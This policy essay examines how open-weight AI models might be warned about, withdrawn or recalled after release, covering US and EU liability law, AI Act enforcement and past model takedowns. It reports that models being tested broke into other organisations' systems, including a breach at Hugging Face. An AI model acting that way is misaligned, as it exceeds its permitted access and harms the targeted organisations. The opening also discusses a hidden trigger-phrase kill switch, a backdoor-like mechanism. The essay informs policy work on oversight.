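Some plant scientists have tried to prepare for recall before release. *A Built-In Strategy to Mitigate Transgene Spreading from Genetically Modified Corn* describes switching off a gene that protects maize from a common weedkiller. If the modified plants spread into another field, a farmer can spray the field with that weedkiller and kill only those plants. A developer might try to train a similar weakness into a model, so that a secret phrase makes it stop working. But a user can block the phrase or try to train the weakness away, and the developer cannot send the phrase to a computer that is offline.

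### Warnings and supply records

When retrieval fails, the maker can still tell people about the danger. Under the law of many American states, a company can be liable if it learns of a serious risk after selling a product and fails to warn users. The best-known statement of this duty is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of American law by the American Law Institute. It asks whether a reasonable seller would have given a warning, and sets four conditions:

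- The seller knows, or ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume they do not know of the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Some states reject this duty or limit it to dangers that existed at the time of sale. The *Restatement* sets a narrower duty to recall. A seller that fails to recall a product is generally liable only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and then ran it carelessly.

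Post-sale warnings largely pass the transfer test in a case like the following. Suppose an open-weight developer discovers that its model gives dangerous drug doses when people ask in Portuguese. Users probably don't know this, and a warning would let them stop using the model for medical questions. The developer cannot identify every user, but it can write to the large hosts and the makers of popular derived models, and post a notice where people download the model.

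Warnings to users work less well against deliberate misuse. If somebody finds a cheap way to turn an open model into a tool for attacking hospitals, warning its users achieves little, because those who would misuse it may welcome the news. Hospitals need the warning, but a public notice would also tell attackers which model to download. The developer could first inform security agencies and software makers privately, as researchers do with software flaws.

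Supply records make warnings faster. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied its ingredients and which businesses it sold to. If a spice is contaminated, inspectors can trace it from one company to the next, although the records don't cover sales to consumers. Companies that use open weights could keep similar records of which model they started from and which customers received their version. Weight files can also be identified more reliably than by a batch number, because anyone can compute a short code, called a hash, that identifies the exact file. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so it identifies only unaltered copies.

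### The EU's new liability rules

Liability holds the maker responsible for harm but does not remove the product from use. It can compensate people who never received a warning, and the prospect of paying may make developers more careful before release. After the StarLink affair, Aventis and a seed company agreed to pay farmers $110 million, but no court could remove the protein from grain already sold.

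The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, so the older rules probably still cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot posted in November, but not later versions.

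Under the EU directive summarised in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and loss of data that is not used for work at all. A company that loses money to hackers cannot claim under it. Contracts cannot exclude the liability, so a disclaimer in a model's licence does not protect the maker against an injured person's claim.

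Software counts as a product whether people buy it on a device, download it or use it as a hosted service, and an AI system's developer is treated as its manufacturer. Pure information, such as an e-book or bare source code, is not a product, but a file that directs a machine to make an object is, so files for printing guns would qualify. A weight file alone is harder to classify, because an AI system normally includes the software around the model. Treating weights as software or as a component makes more sense than treating them as information, since nobody uses them by reading them.

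The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a research model and earns nothing from it should qualify. Moonshot is a harder case, because it gives away weights and also sells access to the same model. heise online's *Software providers beware* reports that people still dispute the exclusion's scope, and according to a chart by the privacy association IAPP (2024), supplying software in return for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. Some open-weight models may not be open source in the required sense. A model whose licence forbids military use, for example, does not fit the directive's description of software that has open source code and that anyone may freely run, change and share.

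If a company builds a commercial product on software that the exclusion covers, the company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in that software. Suppose a German firm builds a home health assistant on a university's open model, and the assistant tells a patient to take a double dose. The patient can sue the firm. If the model came from a commercial developer instead, the patient could also sue that developer as the maker of a defective component. If a product comes from outside the EU, the company that imported it may be liable, so the patient may not have to pursue a developer in Beijing.

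Deliberate misuse would be much harder to bring under these rules. If criminals use a downloaded model to shut down a hospital and a patient is hurt, the patient first has to show that the model was defective. The developer will answer that the model did what its user asked and is no more defective than a knife used in a stabbing. If the victim does establish a defect, the directive holds the manufacturer liable even when somebody else also contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a security hole. Courts may presume a defect when the technical evidence is too difficult for a victim to produce, but nobody yet knows whether they would do so for a model whose user removed its safeguards.

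### How continuing control changes liability

Courts normally judge a product by the safety people could expect when it went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, they judge it by the safety people could expect when that control ended. A company that hosts a model still controls it, so it cannot defend the model's current answers by the standards that applied at launch.

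Under the directive, control includes the ability to supply software updates. An open-weight developer has that ability in the sense that it can publish a safer version, but it cannot install that version on anyone's machine. A court might therefore hold the developer responsible for failing to fix a defect that an update could have fixed. The directive's recitals say that manufacturers should not be liable when an owner fails to install an update they have supplied. The developer could then protect itself by publishing the fix, even if few people switched. This gives it a good reason to keep repairing its models but does not help someone harmed by an old copy.

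Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, while they controlled the product, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on the knowledge available in the world, not on what the particular company knew. A developer that never tried fine-tuning its model to do harm could hardly call the result unknowable after OpenAI published a method for testing this in 2025. The defence would be stronger if the danger arose from a tool invented years after release. EU countries may refuse the defence for some kinds of products, and a few have long done so under the older rules.

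By contrast, the American duty to warn does not depend on control over the product. A developer that learns of a danger after release may have to warn people even if it could not have known about the danger earlier and can no longer change any copies. This is the better rule for open weights, because a developer's ability to warn outlasts its other ways of addressing a danger.

### Would liability end open release by small developers?

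Liability passes the transfer test when a known company with assets releases or uses a model and a victim can trace the harm to it. The main objection is that liability might drive small developers out of open release. Suppose a small company's model runs inside 1,000 commercial products, and its faults cause one injury a year that costs €500,000. If the company sold the model, it could cover this by charging each customer €500 more a year. If it gives the weights away, it has no price to raise, so it may decide to keep its next model closed. Larger rivals could absorb the same claim, so liability could leave users with fewer developers to choose from.

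The EU's exclusion for non-commercial software protects hobbyists and most universities from this liability, but not a start-up that gives away a model in order to sell support for it. If a larger manufacturer builds the start-up's software into a product and has to pay damages, it can normally recover the money from the start-up. The directive lets the manufacturer agree in advance to waive that right if the start-up is small enough. An injured person can still sue the start-up directly.

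Lawmakers could put liability for ordinary faults mainly on companies that sell products built on open models. Those companies choose what the model may do, know their customers and can include the risk in their prices. The original developer would remain liable if it hid a known danger or skipped standard tests. A start-up could then publish weights without being liable for every use of them.

Liability gives small developers too little reason to prevent very large harms, because they can lose no more than their assets. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing €1 billion of damage, so that the expected harm is €1 million. A test costing €100,000 would halve the expected harm, saving society €500,000. But a company with €5 million in assets has an expected loss of only €5,000, and the test would save it €2,500. Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a reason to demand the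 test, but insurers set prices from records of past accidents, and they have very few for open models.

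## EU withdrawal orders and incident duties for downloaded weights

Liability compensates people after a model has harmed them, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission act earlier by asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. These powers also cover companies that give their weights away. The act's definition of a provider, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, includes anyone who develops a model and places it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the supply must be part of a commercial activity. Moonshot, which also sells access to Kimi K3, is much more likely to meet that condition than a hobbyist.

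### What the open-source exemption lifts

The act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model for the authorities, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists only the first two duties as waived for free, open-source models. Open-source developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

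To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a model does not qualify if its licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, or if the developer charges for it.

The exemption removes paperwork that is partly redundant once outsiders can examine the model. It does not apply to models with systemic risk, as Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes, because publishing a dangerous model's weights does not make it safer. According to one of the act's recitals, compliance measures may also be harder to carry out after an open release.

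The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active weight for each word fragment in the data. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would exceed the act's threshold after roughly 16 trillion fragments. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for the older and smaller Kimi K2, so K3.1 Pro very probably exceeds it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it.

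A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Developers usually know this before release, so the rule can give officials the advance notice that the American encryption rule does not. But the provider does not have to wait for a reply before publishing.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation did not change the open-source exemption, the extra duties for models with systemic risk or the recall power. It gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

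Since 2 December 2026, the new law has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not meant to make such material, the ban applies only when such output is foreseeable "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. An open image system that produces such material only after extensive retraining may therefore fall outside the ban.

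A recital says that corrective measures after misuse must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. Lawmakers thus accepted that a developer that releases a system openly cannot do everything a host can. The recital concerns only this ban, but it suggests how the Commission might treat a request to recall a model.

### Duties before and after release

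Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

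An open-weight developer has to do most of its risk reduction before publication, while it can still change every copy. Protecting the weights against theft also serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote for the Commission, turns these duties into detailed steps. It requires developers to protect a model's weights only until they publish them. A model weaker than one already available for download needs no such protection, which is similar to the exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule.

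Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It should release a model only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before release, it also sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the risk factors include damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse. As one safeguard, the code suggests holding back the weights at first and widening access gradually.

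The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and the first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply with the law by other adequate means. Most of the strongest open models therefore come from developers that have not promised to follow the code, though it can still serve as a standard for comparison.

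### Monitoring copies the developer can't see

Signatories also agree to monitor a model after release. Some suggested methods, such as logging requests and answers, work only on the developer's own service. Others are practical for open weights. A developer can collect complaints, pay people who report flaws, and search code repositories, malware collections and public forums for signs of misuse. It can also ask companies that build on the model to report problems.

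The code sets these deadlines for a first report to the authorities:

| Serious incident | Time allowed after the developer learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

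The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The law firm Latham & Watkins complains that the code still leaves the criteria for reporting an incident unclear.

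A larger problem for open weights is that the developer may never learn of an incident. If a gang uses a private copy of a model to help encrypt a hospital's files, the hospital can't tell which model was involved. The two-day deadline starts only if investigators find out from a seized computer or a gang member, and somebody tells the developer. Incident reporting therefore passes the transfer test when an honest user notices a fault or the police trace an attack, but it misses much of the deliberate misuse that worries regulators most.

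### What can "recall" mean for a model?

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before a request is made. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

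The act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* defines recall of a system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal means much the same as it does for consumer goods.

Returning a model is pointless, because a user who sends back the file still has the original. The developer cannot disable a copy on a stranger's computer either. The remaining option is to take the model out of service, which for private copies means asking people to stop using and delete them. In a sensible recall of open weights, the developer would also remove its own download pages, close or repair its hosted service, and warn known hosts and companies that have built on the model.

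If the Commission also uses the definition for systems as a guide for models, a developer can comply even if few people delete their copies, just as a car recall is still valid when many owners ignore it. A stricter reading would require every copy to be deleted, which no developer could do, so the measure would be hard to call appropriate.

A Commission order is more likely to work if it comes before the weights are uploaded. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it has evidence that the provider has probably broken the AI Act and that there is a risk of serious damage. During an evaluation, it can also demand the weights and require the provider to turn off logging that would show what the evaluators do. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of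 Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission may also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This is useful for open weights because someone may invent a dangerous use for a model long after its release. But the Commission still could not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

### How the Commission has used its powers

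The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the rules already apply in full to Kimi K3 but not yet to DeepSeek's original R1.

By early September the Commission had asked several leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It did not name them. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office decided that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. During tests that summer, the two companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems.

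As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not publicly asked any provider to withdraw or recall a model. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were being tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach. A developer could not use this defence for weights it had already published, but the defence would matter for an open model that caused harm during testing before its release.

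### A danger found three months after release

Suppose a Chinese company posts an open model with systemic risk on 1 March and also sells access to it. On 1 June, researchers show that $500 of fine-tuning turns the model into a reliable tool for shutting down hospital networks. A gang then uses it against a hospital in Lyon, and on 10 June French police tell the company that they found its model on a seized server.

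If the company has signed the code, its first report is due by 12 June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the act's scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission by a simple majority vote, and an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures. The Commission could then ask the company to recall the model.

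The company can delete its download pages, fix its hosted service, publish safer weights and ask users to erase the old ones. If it refuses and has a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because the limit is the higher of that amount and 3 per cent of turnover, which would be €6 million. Collecting the fine from a company without offices or assets in Europe would be difficult.

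Hugging Face did not develop the model and does not offer it under its own name, so it is not the provider, and the Commission can't send it an Article 93 request. Hugging Face might still have to act under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. A host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and does not quickly remove it, and national authorities can order hosts to act against particular items. It is unclear whether weights are illegal content if their developer followed the rules and the danger appeared later. A formal recall would strengthen the case that they are. Hugging Face would probably remove the official copy when its owner asked, and would then have to decide what to do about copies posted by others.

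Orders are easier to enforce against a cloud company that sells the model as a ready-made service. National authorities can require the operator of a dangerous AI system to correct, withdraw or recall it, and the company can cut off access for all its customers at once. A cloud company that only rents out machines may not know which models its customers run, and the AI Act does not require it to check.

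A German firm that has built a medical assistant on the model is responsible for its own product. Authorities could make the firm fix the assistant or take it off the market, and the firm knows who its customers are. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the firm also becomes the provider of a new model if its training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If it thinks the Chinese company broke the rules, it can complain through a channel the Commission has set up for such firms.

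The AI Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so nobody can use it to make a student in Lisbon delete weights she downloaded for her own use. Prosecutors can still charge a gang that uses the same weights in an attack.

| Who | What EU law can require | Powers this restores |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Report the incident, take down its files, fix its service, request deletion | Warn; repair for willing users; exclude users and observe use on its own service |
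| Model-hosting site | Perhaps remove the files after a notice or an order | Warn visitors; blocks new downloads from that site only |
| Cloud company selling the model | Correct or close its service | Exclude, repair, observe and warn, for its own customers |
| Downstream developer | Fix, withdraw or recall its product | Repair and warn; exclude and observe if it hosts the product |
| Private user | Nothing under the AI Act | None |

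The Commission could probably get this model removed from its official download pages and most European commercial services within weeks. But no step would let anyone retrieve copies already downloaded, and any gang member who escaped arrest could keep using the model.

### What happened when sites removed models

Developers and hosts have removed models before, usually too late to stop copies from spreading. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers took down their WizardLM-2 models about a day after posting them, because they had forgotten to test for toxic output. Other people had already copied and reposted the weights, so the models stayed available even though Microsoft had withdrawn them quickly and without any dispute.

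Runway, an AI video company, deleted the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Volunteers uploaded a copy to the same site, and many people kept downloading the model. A host that wants to remove a model has to search for copies as well as delete the original.

Users also move models between sites. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

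Removing a dataset has similar limits. LAION, a German non-profit, took down its image dataset LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. The following August, LAION released a cleaned version with 2,236 of the links removed. This gave honest researchers a safer dataset, but it could not change older downloads or the models already trained on them.

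These cases probably make removal look less effective than it is, because journalists write about copies that survive, while an obscure model that disappears completely attracts no attention. Removal also makes a model harder to find, which may be enough to deter people who are only curious.

### How much use runs through hosts

Popular open models quickly become available from many companies. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers within ten days of its release in January 2025, and smaller hosts competed with them. An order for one host to withdraw R1 would therefore have sent most of its customers to another host. There is no reliable public count of how much of a large open model's use is through hosts and how much is on private machines.

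How much misuse an order prevents depends on how much of it runs through hosts that obey the order, and on how many of those hosts' misusers find another copy. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's misuse runs through such hosts. If a quarter of those misusers switch to another host or a private copy, the order prevents 60 per cent of all misuse. If nine in ten switch, it prevents only 8 per cent. Amateurs are probably closer to the first case and organised criminals to the second.

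The size of the largest models makes switching harder, but not by much for a group with money. A compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about a dozen advanced chips, which the group can rent instead of buying. At $3 an hour each, twelve chips would cost about $6,000 for a week.

A user who accepts slower output can run the model without those chips. The computer has to read only about 52 gigabytes of compressed weights for each word fragment, so a large server that holds the whole model in ordinary memory and reads 500 gigabytes a second could produce nearly ten fragments a second. That is fast enough for one person, though too slow for a busy company, and the server would cost far less than twelve advanced chips.

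Cloud companies are therefore useful chokepoints, in Khawam's sense, for limiting business use of the largest models and attackers who rent machines from companies that check their customers. They offer little control over smaller models or attackers who can rent abroad.

### The American dispute over Chinese models

The United States also debated in 2026 whether to act against Chinese open models and the companies that distribute them, in a dispute that began largely over copying. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, according to Truth on the Market, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that releasing a model openly did not excuse taking American intellectual property, and raised the possibility of sanctions.

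Supporters of a tough response can argue that a company should not profit from copying a competitor's model, giving the result away and selling services around it. They can also argue that the US government cannot control a laboratory in Beijing but can penalize American hosts, which are known companies with assets. Penalties for hosting a model would make most American businesses stop using it, whether the aim was to punish copying or to limit a dangerous capability.

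Truth on the Market argues that restrictions would not address the conduct behind the complaint. If Moonshot copied Fable, it did so through fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's service, and Anthropic was in the best position to notice. The article also warns that banning Chinese models would protect a few American companies from competition and deprive network defenders of cheap tools.

Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He favours chip controls, action against large-scale copying, and compulsory safety testing of sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Anthropic would benefit from the first two, but its opposition to a ban goes against its commercial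 interest, since open models compete with its own.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, which supports the point about defenders. According to Martin, OpenAI afterwards gave Hugging Face access to its models without the usual filters. Hosted models can therefore also meet this need if the host vets defenders before an emergency.

The legal tools for restricting hosts are also disputed. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to named foreign parties. SiliconANGLE describes a listing as effectively banning American companies from accessing the models without a licence. Truth on the Market says a listing would not stop Americans from downloading a public model, which is closer to how the list works. If Moonshot were listed, a host might need a licence to share technical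 fixes with the company, but not to copy a public file.

Treasury sanctions could go further and stop a host from paying Moonshot. But the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Whether the exemption covers weights is a similar question to whether weights are speech. A repository that offers weights as a free download would have a stronger claim to the exemption than a cloud company that charges for a model's answers.

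The US government could also follow its 2024 action against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and from updating existing copies, but did not penalise people who kept using them. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban gradually ended most use. A downloaded copy of Kimi K3 needs no updates, so it would work as well as before under a similar order.
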